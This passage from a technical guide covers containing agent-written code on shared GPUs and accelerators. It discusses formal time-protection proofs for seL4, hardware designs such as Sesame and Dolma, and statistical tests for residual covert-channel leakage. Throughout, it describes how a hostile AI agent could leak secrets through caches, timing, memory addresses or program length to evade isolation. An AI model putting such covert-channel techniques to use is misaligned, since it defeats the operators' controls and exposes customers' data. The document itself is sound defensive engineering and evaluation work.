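Labels control data flow at the points where software passes a value from one place to another. They don't apply when A's GPU program displaces B's data from the L2 cache, because that involves no value to label or tool call to block.

An operator could try to label time too. Once the agent's program has made a decision based on the payroll, the timing of every later action might depend on that decision, so every later action would need the payroll label, even an email that says only "hello". On a shared GPU, the label would also have to spread to B's programs, because A's work affects their speed. Almost every flow would then be forbidden. Chip designers can label the signals inside a processor, where a signal's arrival time is part of the design, but labels in a serving engine or an agent don't cover those signals.

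A proof about labels also assumes that the hardware keeps each domain's memory separate. The table lists the ways the payroll data could leak and what is needed to block each one.

| How the payroll data could leak | What labels can do | What else the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent emails the file to Carla | Block the email | Correct labels on the file |
| The agent emails "hello" only if the average is high | Block it, if they also track decisions | A limit on retries, since a blocked run can still reveal a bit |
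| The model server puts A's data in B's answer | Block it with GIFT's ownership checks, or rule out mixing inside the model with a proof | A correct driver and separate memory |
| B's program reads what A left in GPU memory | Nothing, if the program bypasses the monitor | Memory clearing between users |
| B tests whether A has sent a particular text | Separate the caches | Nothing more for this leak |
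| A's program signals through the L2 cache, memory barriers or the PCIe link | Nothing | Hardware that A and B don't share, or turns of fixed length with a complete reset |
| A's program signals through the time at which it finishes | Nothing | Results released at set times |

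## Proving that a design does not leak

Unlike labels, fixed-length turns can stop customer A's program from signalling to customer B through a cache, provided the reset between turns is complete. Measurements may reveal a leak in such a design, but they cover only the programs that someone thought to run. A proof can cover every program and every secret, as long as its assumptions hold on the actual machine.

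### What a machine-checked proof covers

To produce a machine-checked proof, people write a mathematical model of a system, a statement about that model, and a step-by-step argument for the statement. A program called a proof assistant checks every step, so mistakes in the reasoning are very unlikely to go unnoticed. But the statement may still be weaker than readers suppose, or the real machine may behave differently from the model.

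The most relevant example is seL4, the small operating-system kernel to which Ge and colleagues added time protection. Buckley and colleagues describe its proofs as a series of levels. The top level consists of security statements, such as that one domain can't learn another's secrets. The levels below it are a specification of each system call, the C code, and the binary that the processor runs. Refinement proofs connect the levels by showing that each one does only what the level above allows. The whole collection is well over a million lines long.

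By 2013, researchers had proved that seL4 satisfies the untimed form of noninterference, which rules out storage channels through any state in the model. The seL4 Foundation reports that the isolation proof is now also complete for 64-bit Arm processors, under a published list of assumptions. But the model contains no caches or clock, so two runs that differ only in speed count as identical.

Code can also pass a refinement proof and still leak a secret. If the specification of a random-number function allows it to return any integer, code that returns A's secret number satisfies that specification. The seL4 researchers avoided this problem by specifying exactly one observable result for each situation. They couldn't do the same for timing, because manufacturers deliberately leave a processor's internal behaviour unspecified so that they can improve later chips.

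### Treating time as a stored value

The 2019 proposal by Heiser and colleagues treats each step's duration as an unspecified function of the hardware's state, so the proof doesn't have to calculate any times. It only has to show that A can't influence the hardware state that B's steps use.

Heiser and colleagues sketched the argument for each kind of step. An ordinary instruction uses cache space that the kernel has either reserved for B or cleared before B's turn. A system call runs kernel code, but B has its own copy of that code, and the small amount of data that all copies share must be in a state that doesn't depend on A. When a timer interrupt ends the turn, padding makes the switch finish at a fixed time, which can be verified in the proof by comparing two clock readings.

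The argument doesn't depend on what A's program does, so nobody has to analyse the agent's code before running it. This is essential if the agent has just written the code.

### Touched addresses

This plan was harder to carry out than expected because caches are sensitive to the order in which a program accesses memory, and processors may rearrange that order in undocumented ways. Buckley and colleagues therefore replaced the exact sequence of accesses with a set of touched addresses, which contains every address the system might access during a domain's turn.

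Suppose A owns addresses 1 to 4, B owns addresses 5 to 8, and the kernel has given them separate parts of the cache. A makes a system call that looks up one entry in a table stored at addresses 1 and 2. Which entry the kernel reads depends on A's secret, so the specification records the whole table:

touched addresses = {1, 2}; A's partition = {1, 2, 3, 4}; {1, 2} ⊆ {1, 2, 3, 4}.

The processor might read address 1, address 2, or both in either order. The proof shows that no sequence of operations on the two addresses can change B's part of the cache.

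If the table extended to address 5, the check would fail even if the kernel never used that entry, so recording too many addresses can cause a false alarm. A leak could also be missed if too few are recorded. The model therefore treats any access to an unrecorded address as an error, and the refinement proofs have to show that this error never happens.

Caches and other state inside the processor core need no such record, because the proof assumes that A has filled all of this state with secrets and relies on the reset to remove them. The proof also assumes that the order of B's memory accesses depends only on hardware state that B is allowed to observe. A prefetcher that chose what to load for B based on A's part of the cache would violate this assumption.

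### A theorem with conditions

The main theorem of Buckley and colleagues, which they checked with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, has this form:

If Conf(K) holds, every touched address lies in the running domain's partition, and the domain switch is correct, then Conf⁺(K) holds.

For a kernel model K, Conf(K) means that when two runs differ only in another domain's secrets, the running domain sees the same values and has the same set of touched addresses. Conf⁺(K) means that the caches, the other hidden state and the exact clock time are also the same. The policy requires separate treatment for addresses that hold the kernel's shared data.

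The theorem applies to any kernel that meets the conditions, but Buckley and colleagues had not yet proved that seL4 meets them. Adding touched addresses to the specification broke hundreds of existing proofs that relied on memory reads changing nothing, because every read now added an address to the set of touched addresses. When the paper appeared, the researchers had made little progress repairing the refinement proofs.

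Whether a switch is correct also depends on the processor. An ordinary instruction-set manual specifies what each instruction computes but not what affects its speed. The hardware-software contract for time protection adds the missing promises:

- Software can partition or reset all hidden state that affects timing.
- A reset finishes within a known maximum time, and its duration depends only on state inside the core.
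- Software can wait until a fixed time after the interrupt that ends a turn.
- The time to reach an address through a shared cache depends only on addresses that compete for the same space.

The fence.t instruction on the CVA6 core provides both the reset and the waiting. Wistoff and colleagues later ran an experimental version of seL4 with a similar reset on the faster OpenC910, which suggests the contract isn't limited to very simple cores.

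Working out the contract exposed a mistake in the original design. Ge and colleagues' kernel loaded its shared data into the cache at every switch, to leave the cache in a known state. Buckley and colleagues realised that ordinary reads can't guarantee this unless the manufacturer specifies how the cache chooses which data to replace. They then found that the kernel could divide nearly all the shared data between domains. The only data still shared is a link to the next domain, which is public and which the kernel always accesses in the same way.

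They also repeated the earlier attack through shared kernel code, this time on CVA6. When the sender and receiver used one copy of the kernel, the channel carried 9.6 thousandths of a bit per turn, against a noise threshold of 0.1 thousandths. With separate copies, the measured rate fell to the threshold. This result agrees with the theorem but covers only one channel.

The theorem covers only a single core running one thread at a time. It leaves out contention for buses and memory controllers, and it allows no communication between domains, so it doesn't cover a queue that passes tool-call results to another domain. Even if domain A can only send messages to domain B, the kernel has to write each message into B's memory, and the time this takes can reveal something about B. Padding the operation isn't enough, because the write also leaves traces in caches that A can observe afterwards.

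Work has continued since 2023. In *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*, Liang (2025) demonstrated a proof method on a small part of the kernel and argued that it would scale to the rest. In *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (July 2026), Sison wrote that the proofs "rely entirely on a new hardware–software contract". In *Where are we with time protection?*, a talk at the seL4 Summit on 2 September 2026, Sison still described the verification as ongoing. Sison reported that a new approach to one key part, extending down to the C code, had removed the main cause of broken proofs, and that the team had built time-protected communication between domains on Cheshire, a RISC-V system. seL4 therefore has a complete proof against storage channels but only a conditional one against timing channels.

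### The same proof on a GPU

A proof for a GPU would have to satisfy similar conditions. Current commercial GPUs aren't known to satisfy most of them.

| Condition | Known to hold? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A complete list of state that affects timing | No | NVIDIA doesn't document its memory system in enough detail, and researchers had to discover the GH200's shared page-migration counters by experiment |
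| A reliable reset of all that state | No | NVIDIA GPUs showed no leak in the LeftoverLocals tests, but clearing data doesn't necessarily reset everything that affects timing |
| A guaranteed maximum switching time | No | Researchers have measured switches and time slices, but NVIDIA doesn't guarantee the results |
| No concurrent sharing | Only if the operator arranges it | One customer can have the whole GPU for a turn, but the CPU cores, host memory and PCIe link need the same treatment |
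| A documented instruction set | Partly | NVIDIA documents PTX in detail but the GPU's own machine instructions only briefly; AMD publishes manuals for its GPUs' instructions |
| Memory that keeps its values | No | Rowhammer changes data on several workstation cards, and newer memory such as HBM3 remains untested |

Completing the list is difficult even with full access to a design. *VeriCHERI* (2024) examined CHERIoT Ibex, a small processor core that protects memory with capabilities, which are pointers that carry their own access rights. Proving that programs couldn't forge these rights required a list of every place in the core that could hold a capability. The first list was incomplete, so the proof failed. After several attempts, the list had 40 places, including 31 general registers and a buffer inside the instruction pipeline. *VeriCHERI* also found that an attacker could learn two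 bits about any protected memory location by measuring a program's running time.

This method works because the proof fails if the list is missing an item. But it requires the chip's circuit description, which outsiders don't have for an H100. They can keep testing the chip, but finding no more hidden state wouldn't show that their list was complete.

Buckley and colleagues explain that if the switch fully resets a component, the proof doesn't need to record how programs used it. For a partitioned component, the proof must record which partition each operation affects. A GPU that reset its whole L2 cache between turns would therefore be easier to verify than one that divided the cache between customers.

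The maximum switching time has to be proven, because a hostile program can look for a slower case than any tested. Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues (2026) report in *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* that, even for seL4, they are still establishing reliable limits on the kernel's loops and the durations of individual instructions. On a GPU, the limit would also have to cover the firmware, unfinished memory operations, and a GPU kernel written to resist being stopped.

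The proof requires knowing what every instruction can read or change, but not what the agent's program computes. An undocumented instruction that reads a counter affected by another customer could invalidate the guarantee. Documenting PTX alone isn't enough, because a program can supply machine code directly.

The proof would also have to cover the software that performs the switch. seL4 has roughly 10,000 lines of C, while NVIDIA's driver has about 1.4 million, so verifying the whole driver is unrealistic. An operator could instead give each customer a virtual machine with its own driver, and use a small verified program to stop the GPU, reset it, wait for a fixed time and then assign it to the next machine. The guarantee would hold even if a driver were hostile, provided that the driver couldn't alter the firmware and the manufacturer specified a complete reset.

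### Sesame's separate queues and steady traffic

Designers can also build isolation into an accelerator from the start. *SESAME* (Banerjee, Ramrakhyani and colleagues, 2020) does this for a chip that runs neural networks. Its prototype, built on an FPGA (a chip with reconfigurable circuits), supports up to four customers at once. One unit loads data into scratch memory, another does the arithmetic, and a third stores the results, with queues connecting the units.

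In an ordinary shared queue, customer B's requests wait behind customer A's, so B can estimate how busy A is. Sesame gives each customer private queues. It also divides scratch memory into 16 KB regions, records who owns each region, and checks every access against that record. It overwrites private data with zeros before another customer can use the space.

A neural network's memory traffic changes from layer to layer, which can reveal the network's structure. Sesame's traffic shaper hides these changes much as Telekine does, by sending equal-sized requests at fixed intervals and filling any gaps with fake ones. A customer using the whole prototype always appears to transfer 400 MB per second.

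The last defence prevents leaks through the timing of arithmetic. Suppose a calculation needs 1,000 multiplications, but 400 of them involve a zero. A chip that skips those finishes after 600, so its speed reveals how many zeros the data contains. Sesame defines instructions that turn off such shortcuts for private data. The prototype's arithmetic units already took the same time for all inputs, so Banerjee and colleagues didn't build a separate constant-time mode.

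The slowdown depends on how customers share the chip and which form of encryption protects their data in memory:

| Use of the accelerator | With QARMA-128 encryption | With AES-128 encryption |
|---|---|---|
| One customer at a time | 3.77–25.81% | 4.92–34.87% |
| Four customers at once | 3.31–12.78% | 4.86–16.73% |

The paper's abstract gives an overhead range of 3.96–34.87%, although the detailed results start at 3.31%. Each figure compares a protected version with an unprotected one that has the same share of the hardware. The percentage is lower with four simultaneous customers partly because each is already limited to a quarter of the accelerator. The researchers imitated encryption with a fixed delay, so a real encryption circuit might give different results.

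The evidence for these defences varies. The queues and memory checks apply to every request, whatever program a customer runs. If the circuits are correct, B can't read A's region or occupy A's queue. To test the memory checks, Banerjee and colleagues changed a program so that it tried to use a region it didn't own, and the hardware blocked it. After a customer had finished, reads returned zeros. But the researchers didn't prove that the circuits always behave this way.

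The test of the traffic shaper used a classifier that tried to find where each layer of a neural network began. Without shaping, the classifier found every boundary in AlexNet and two VGG networks with no false alarms. With shaping, it could still be set to flag every boundary in AlexNet, but only 3% of its detections were correct. For VGG16, about 0.01% were correct. These results are good evidence that the shaper stops this particular attack, but they don't rule out a better one. The tests measured only total bandwidth, for example, and the shaper sends its fake requests to idle memory banks, so an observer who could time individual banks might still learn something.

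A further difficulty with agent code is that Sesame lets programs choose between shaped and ordinary memory instructions. The shaped ones protect a program's data, but agent code can use the ordinary ones to signal deliberately. An operator would therefore have to enforce shaping for every customer and use Sesame's option to run programs for a fixed period instead of letting them finish early.

### Calculating with data that software can't reveal

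Sesame separates customers from each other, but a program can still misuse the data it has permission to process. *Data-Oblivious ML Accelerators using Hardware Security Extensions* (ElAtali, Jekel and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with an accelerator called Dolma. It works with BliMe, a CPU design that marks secret data as "blinded". Software can calculate with blinded data, but the hardware stops any program that uses it to decide which instruction runs next or which memory address to access. Results leave the machine only in encrypted form. The client has to trust the hardware but not the server's software.

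Dolma adds these restrictions to Gemmini, a matrix accelerator that calculates C = A × B + D. Each row has a tag, which is 0 for public data and a different number for each security domain. If a payroll row with tag 3 passes through a model with tag 0, the output row has tag 3. The hardware stops the calculation if it also involves a row with tag 7.

Dolma avoids adding tracking circuits to every multiplier, which would take a lot of extra hardware, because Gemmini's rows always take the same number of clock cycles to pass through the array. Dolma calculates the output tag in advance and sends it through a small separate queue that takes equally long. In tests with the image model ResNet-50, the largest configuration ran 4.4% slower than an unprotected Gemmini. It used 16.7% more of the FPGA's resources and an estimated 16.5% more power.

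ElAtali and colleagues also gave a machine-checked proof in F*, a programming language designed for such proofs. They call an accelerator operation safe if changing only its blinded inputs can change only its blinded outputs. They proved that adding safe operations to the BliMe model reveals no blinded data, and that a simplified model of Dolma is safe. The proof doesn't cover the circuit. Safety is defined by output values, not by how long an operation takes, so the claim that Dolma's timing is constant depends on the design of the array.

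This approach suits hostile agent code unusually well because a program that can't make decisions based on the salaries can't signal their average by finishing early. The same restriction rules out ordinary algorithms for sorting the payroll, which branch on the numbers they compare, so the agent would need algorithms that perform the same steps for all data.

The protection fails if the agent's model has already read the payroll. The model could write the salaries into the program as ordinary numbers, or choose a longer program when the average is high. The tags wouldn't reveal this because the hardware requires instructions to be public. To get Dolma's guarantee, an operator would have to keep the file's contents away from the model and let the agent write its program from a description of the file, such as the column names.

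Extending Dolma to GPUs would take more work. GPU kernels can branch, and some accelerators skip zeros or use other shortcuts that depend on the data. ElAtali and colleagues expect that the hardware would need to disable these shortcuts for blinded data but could keep them for public data. They also doubt that one tag per row would be enough for a general-purpose GPU.

*PAGURUS* (Piccolboni, Di Guglielmo and Carloni, 2018) takes a simpler approach. It leaves the accelerator unchanged and surrounds it with a circuit that checks tags on incoming data and adds tags to the results. The tags sit at intervals within the data. If an attacker overwrites the input, for example through a buffer overflow, they probably overwrite a tag too, and the circuit stops the accelerator when it reads that tag.

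Piccolboni and colleagues measure "information leakage" as the share of the output that the accelerator produces before it reaches a damaged tag. With one tag for every 1,024 pixels, an accelerator that processes 16 pixels at a time may release many results before it reaches a damaged tag, while one that loads all 1,024 first releases none. Zero leakage in this sense doesn't mean noninterference, because the accelerator could still take longer for some secret images than for others. PAGURUS is useful against corrupted inputs, but it provides no evidence for claims about timing.

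### Checking the circuit itself

Proving that a finished design has constant timing or a complete reset requires examining its circuit. Before a chip goes into production, its designers write a register-transfer-level (RTL) description, which specifies how every stored bit changes in each clock cycle. Because the description includes timing, a timing leak appears as a signal whose value in some cycle depends on a secret.

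Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hardware Information-Flow Tracking for Pre-Silicon Security Testing*, use this form of noninterference:

For every cycle K and any two runs with the same public inputs in every cycle, output(K) = output′(K).

If the output signals that an instruction has finished, the formula rules out any effect of the secrets on when it finishes. A direct check requires two copies of the circuit. Flow tracking uses one copy and gives each signal a taint bit that shows whether a secret might have affected that signal.

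Taint rules have to balance precision against speed. Consider an AND gate, whose output y is 1 only when both inputs, a and b, are 1. A rough rule taints y whenever either input is tainted. If a is secret and b is a public 0, though, y is 0 whatever a is, so the rough rule raises a false alarm. The precise rule is

yᵗ = aᵗ·bᵗ + aᵗ·b + a·bᵗ,

where t marks a taint bit, · means "and", and + means "or". Using precise rules everywhere slowed the simulation of one large processor by a factor of about 144.

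Fan and colleagues start with rough rules, and each time the simulation produces a false alarm, a solver finds a small set of places where more precise rules would have prevented it. This reduced the average slowdown from 34.65 times to 1.79 times across six versions of open RISC-V processors. They then ran 200,000 random tests of 50 instructions each and found no real leaks.

That result isn't a proof, because a leak might require a sequence that the tests didn't include. The tests also used only instructions that should take constant time, and they left out the memory system, where many GPU leaks occur. Fan and colleagues expect the method to work on other hardware, but they tested no accelerators. The method needs fewer resources, so it could still help a GPU manufacturer find leaks early enough to change the design.

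*Granite* (2026) presents a method for proving that a processor's circuit satisfies a leakage contract. The method divides the proof into parts because a whole processor has too many possible states to examine at once. One common contract allows timing to depend only on memory addresses, branch decisions, and the inputs of instructions whose duration varies.

Such a contract helps programmers who write cryptographic software, because they can keep secrets out of those places. It doesn't confine hostile code, which can put a secret into a memory address on purpose. For agent code, a circuit proof would need to establish the time-protection contract instead, including a complete reset between customers. The manufacturer would have to write this proof or give an independent auditor access to the RTL.

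### Chips that follow a fixed schedule

Dolma could use simple tags because the timing of its matrix array never changes. A statically scheduled chip extends this idea to a whole processor. Before a program starts, the compiler decides which unit will perform each operation and in which clock cycle. Groq, for example, describes its AI processors this way. In the ideal case,

duration(program, data) = duration(program).

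A chip like this should be easier to verify than a GPU. Memory that the compiler manages directly can replace caches, and the chip doesn't need a branch predictor, so there is less hidden state to list and reset. The compiler can also calculate how long a program will run, so the operator knows in advance whether the program fits into a turn and doesn't have to interrupt it.

A chip with a fixed schedule still needs fixed turns, because the running time depends on the program, and an agent that has read a secret can signal it by choosing a short or a long program. The operator also has to clear the chip's memory between customers and control the links to the host, which may not follow the schedule. The data might still affect timing if the chip slows its clock when it gets hot.

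The hardware must also enforce the limits the proof relies on. Otherwise, hostile code could bypass the compiler and submit instructions that break the schedule. A proof could also cover the compiler, but only if the chip rejects any instructions the compiler didn't produce.

Statically scheduled chips are better suited to serving models than to running agent-written code. A model does much the same calculations for each token, while generated programs often contain loops and branches whose running time depends on the data. An operator could serve the model on such a chip and run the agent's code on separate CPUs, where the seL4 approach is closest to a complete proof.

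## Testing for the leakage that remains

No one has yet proved that a commercial GPU prevents data from leaking between customers, so an operator who runs agent code on one has to measure any remaining leakage. To test the specimen claim, the evaluator can change customer A's secrets and check whether customer B's programs still receive the same values at the same times. The evaluator can play both customers, using two accounts on the operator's own machine and invented secrets, with no real customer's work on the hardware.

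The test has six steps:

1. List every component that A and B share, whether at the same time or in turns.
2. Put a sender in A's sandbox and a cooperating receiver in B's.
3. Change only the sender's secret from round to round, in random order.
4. Record everything the receiver can observe.
5. Compare the result with a control in which the secrets are shuffled.
6. Repeat the test after every change to the driver, the firmware or the placement of customers.

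### Setting up the sender and receiver

The test may miss leakage through components that are not on its list, because a sender written for the L2 cache may never exercise the PCIe link. The tables of GPU parts and shared resources in earlier sections are a starting point, but researchers keep identifying more components. Nazaraliyev and colleagues added page-migration counters and a driver module on the GH200. *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* adds two circuits inside each SM that handle reads from the L1 cache. The list should also record which memory controller serves each GPU. Song and colleagues confirmed this mapping from each GPU's PCIe address before their main placement test.

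Both programs should run in the sandboxes, driver versions and time slices that customers will get. The evaluator needs a sender for each component. Each sender should be tried at several speeds, since a channel that is too noisy at one speed may work at a slower one. Song and colleagues' channel had an error rate of about 9% at 100 bits per second but no more than 2% at 20 to 50.

A test that finds no leak may be broken. In Song and colleagues' first transmission, the receiver did no better than chance because it had not yet determined which reading meant 1. An evaluator who stopped there would have wrongly concluded that the machine did not leak. It is therefore worth running the same pair of programs with the protection switched off, to confirm that they can detect a leak.

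### Changing only the secret

Readings on real hardware drift. In Song and colleagues' tests, the receiver's normal reading time moved by 250 to 400 nanoseconds within a minute, while the signal was only about 80 nanoseconds. If the sender transmits 0 for a minute and then 1 for a minute, drift can look like a leak or hide one. They solved this by measuring the two conditions back to back and comparing them in pairs. Choosing a new random secret for every round also helps.

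The receiver should record returned values, errors and event counts as well as times. If A and B take turns, the receiver should also record the length of its own turns and the gaps between them, as Ge and colleagues did. Some leaks arrive late, as they can through the GH200's counters, so the evaluator should compare each reading with the current round's secret and those from earlier rounds.

### The shuffled control

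Even without a leak, a limited set of readings will show some connection to the secrets by chance. To find out how much, Ge and colleagues reassigned the readings to randomly chosen secrets, which destroys any real connection. They calculated the apparent leak in the shuffled data, repeated the shuffle and calculation 100 times, and worked out a limit that a channel with no leak would exceed only about 5% of the time. A measurement above this limit, which is the noise threshold in the earlier CPU results, is evidence of a leak.

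Many other statistical tests assume that readings are independent, but each measurement changes the caches that the next one uses. In *SILENT*, Dunsche, Erinola and colleagues (2025) found that this makes several common tools report leaks that don't exist or miss real ones, depending on how the readings are related. Their tool estimates how long the dependence lasts and resamples the data in blocks of that length. The shuffled control avoids this problem when the secrets are chosen at random rather than in a fixed pattern.

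### What each measure can miss

Researchers mostly report leaks as classifier accuracy, AUC or mutual information.

To measure classifier accuracy, the evaluator trains a program to guess the secret and counts how often it is right on new readings. A score reliably above chance proves a leak, but a low score may only mean that the classifier is weak. The measure that matters is the Bayes risk, the lowest error rate that any attacker could achieve. *F-BLEAU* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2019) showed that some classifiers approach this rate as the number of samples grows, but that no method can guarantee how close it is after a given number. On one simulated system, a method that compares each reading with the most similar earlier one needed 333 examples to get close to the Bayes risk, while counting frequencies needed 35,016. On another system, designed to mislead the first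 method, counting needed fewer examples. The paper recommends trying several methods.

Accuracy can also hide a leak if some secrets are more common than others. Suppose the secret is 0 in 90% of runs and 1 in the rest, and a slow reading occurs in half the runs with a 1 and a tenth of the runs with a 0. After a slow reading, the chance of a 1 rises from 10% to 36%, but 0 is still the better guess. The best classifier therefore always answers 0 and scores 90%, the same as it would without any readings, although each run leaks about 0.06 bits. Making all secrets equally likely avoids this problem.

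AUC measures only whether readings tend to be higher under one condition than under another. Suppose B's reads always take 100 nanoseconds when A sends 0, and take either 90 or 110, equally often, when A sends 1. The AUC is exactly 0.5, the same as for random guessing, yet B can identify every bit. An AUC well below 0.5 also indicates a leak, because B can reverse its guesses.

An AUC near 0.5 means little without a margin of error. In an early test of GPUs on separate memory controllers, Song and colleagues measured 0.551 from 24 pairs of readings, with a 95% interval from 0.40 to 0.70. That result was consistent with either no leak or a substantial one. Their later test, with 40 pairs and verified placement, was much more informative.

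Mutual information is the average number of bits that a reading reveals about the secret. To calculate it, the evaluator builds a channel matrix, a table of how often each reading occurs for each secret. If the readings have the same distribution for every secret, nothing leaks. For a secret S and a reading T,

I(S; T) = H(T) − H(T | S),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the reading, in bits, and H(T | S) is the uncertainty that remains once the secret is known.

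Mutual information can pick up differences that AUC misses, but the result depends on how the evaluator groups the readings. Ge and colleagues treated time as continuous because treating times as unrelated categories might miss a leak. The measure covers only the signals that the sender tried, and because it is an average, it can make a rare but severe leak look minor. A fault that reveals a 256-bit key once in 10,000 runs averages 0.0256 bits per run, and a test of 10,000 runs has a 37% chance of never triggering it.

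### What a clean result leaves open

Estimates of mutual information are usually too high when there are few samples. *Hybrid Statistical Estimation of Mutual Information and its Application to Information Flow* (2018) gives a standard approximation for this bias. For x secrets, y possible readings and n samples, it is, in bits,

bias ≈ (x − 1)(y − 1) ÷ (2n × ln 2).

Suppose the sender uses two symbols, the evaluator sorts the receiver's times into 100 bins, and the test collects 10,000 samples. The bias is then

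99 ÷ (2 × 10,000 × 0.693) ≈ 0.0071 bits per symbol.

At 10,000 symbols per second, this is about 70 bits per second. A machine with no leak would appear to leak at that rate, so without a control, a real leak of similar size could be mistaken for sampling error.

The shuffled control reduces this blind spot but doesn't remove it. In this example, the shuffled estimates would average 0.00714 bits, with a 95% limit of about 0.00889. A real leak of 0.00175 bits per symbol, or 17.5 bits per second, would raise the expected measurement only to that limit, so the test would miss it about half the time, even though a leak at that rate would expose a 256-bit key in about 15 seconds.

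More samples reduce both figures in proportion:

| Samples | Time to collect | Bias, as a leak rate | Leak missed about half the time | Time for that leak to reveal a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 second | 71 bits per second | 17.5 bits per second | 15 seconds |
| 100,000 | 10 seconds | 7.1 | 1.75 | 2.4 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 100 seconds | 0.71 | 0.175 | 24 minutes |
| 10,000,000 | 17 minutes | 0.071 | 0.0175 | 4 hours |

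Collecting samples takes longer when customers take turns. If each customer gets 250 turns per second and sends one symbol per turn, a million samples take 67 minutes.

These figures assume that every bin contains plenty of readings. The formula becomes unreliable when some readings are very rare, and shuffling the data then gives a better estimate of the bias. Strict guarantees are also much weaker than these averages. Under a bound in *Assessing Web Fingerprinting Risk* (2024), an evaluator would need 30,000 samples to be 95% confident that the estimate is within one bit of the truth. That guarantee would be useless here because a channel with two symbols can't carry more than one bit per symbol.

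*Prevention of Microarchitectural Covert Channels on an Open-Source 64-bit RISC-V Core* shows this effect in tests of a million samples each. After the first version of a cache reset, the channel matrix no longer had an obvious pattern, but the measurement was still 10.4 thousandths of a bit, above the noise threshold of 6.0. After a more thorough reset, the measurement was 33.3, below a threshold of 39.1, which counts as no evidence of a leak. But the second threshold was so high that the test might have missed a leak as small as the first.

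An evaluator should therefore decide the smallest leak that matters before choosing the number of samples. Dunsche and colleagues' tool can estimate the number needed from a short trial run, and it can ignore differences below a threshold the user sets as negligible. In their tests, a timing difference of about 20 clock cycles in an encryption program counted as a leak under a strict setting but not when the threshold was 100 nanoseconds. For hostile code, the operator should derive the threshold from the limit on total leakage in the isolation claim.

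### Why testing can't prove that nothing leaks

One pair of runs with reliably different readings refutes the guarantee in the specimen claim, but no number of matching runs can establish it, because the next sender might use a different component or a better encoding. Ge and colleagues therefore tested their data only for evidence of a leak.

Random testing can cover programs that nobody thought to write. In *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak*, Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues (2025) built a tool that generates random programs for both sides of a boundary on a CPU. It runs them with different victim data but the same attacker data, and checks whether the attacker's readings change. In 88 machine-days on six Intel and AMD processors, the tool ran almost 30 million programs and found four new leaks, with only two false alarms. One of the leaks let a virtual machine on an AMD Zen 4 processor read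 another's cached memory bit by bit.

Even this tool missed some leaks it was capable of finding. When the researchers repeated their successful tests with different random programs, 4% of the repeats found nothing. The tool also didn't cover memory shared between domains or attacks that train another domain's branch predictor. Its main test allowed the victim's memory addresses to leak, since most operating systems permit that. A test for hostile agent code can't allow this, because the code could encode a secret in the addresses it uses. A GPU version would also need to generate GPU instructions and control how the driver switches between customers.

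### Retesting after a change

Small changes can reopen a leak or show that a fix never worked. Oleksenko and colleagues tested a proposed Linux patch for a leak through the processor's division circuit. The patch ran a harmless division to clear the circuit, but in the wrong part of the system, so the leak remained. Linux's developers nearly accepted it before reviewers intervened. Another fix stopped the Meltdown leak but left a second one open until the researchers also cleared some internal buffers.

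GPU operators have the same reasons to retest. Song and colleagues' signal depended on the IOMMU setting and the choice of memory controller, so a change to either could reopen the leak. New hardware also needs its own test. *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* reports that the usable bandwidth of the channels inside the SMs grew from the V100 to the A100 and again to the H100.

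The evaluator can keep the sender and receiver programs and run them automatically before each update goes into service. The list of shared components also needs regular review, since an old test can't detect a channel that researchers discovered later.

### What to ask a provider for

A customer renting a GPU usually can't inspect the whole machine, and should get the provider's permission before testing it. The provider should be able to supply most of the following:

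| Evidence | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The exact claim, including the secrets, the observer, the permitted outputs and any leak rate | "Isolated" may cover reading memory but not timing |
| GPU model, driver and firmware versions, sharing mode, IOMMU setting and memory-controller placement | A result applies only to the configuration tested |
| A list of shared components, including those nobody has tested | Gaps in the list are gaps in the test |
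| The sender and receiver programs, with the signals and speeds tried | A weak sender can make a leaky machine look clean |
| Results with the protection switched off | They show that the test can detect a leak |
| Raw readings, sample counts, shuffled controls and all failed runs | Another evaluator can check the analysis |
| The smallest leak the test would reliably detect, in bits per second | The customer can compare it with the size and lifetime of a key |
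| The manufacturer's commitments on resets, maximum switching times and resistance to Rowhammer | Testing can't establish these for every program |
| Any formal proof, with its assumptions and the parts of the system it covers | The proof may leave out timing or the GPU |
| The date of the last test, later changes and known unfixed leaks | An old result may no longer apply |

If the provider reports "no leakage found" but can't say how small a leak the test would have detected, the customer can't put an upper limit on the leak rate. For hostile code, it is safer to assume that the channels researchers have measured on similar hardware are still open.
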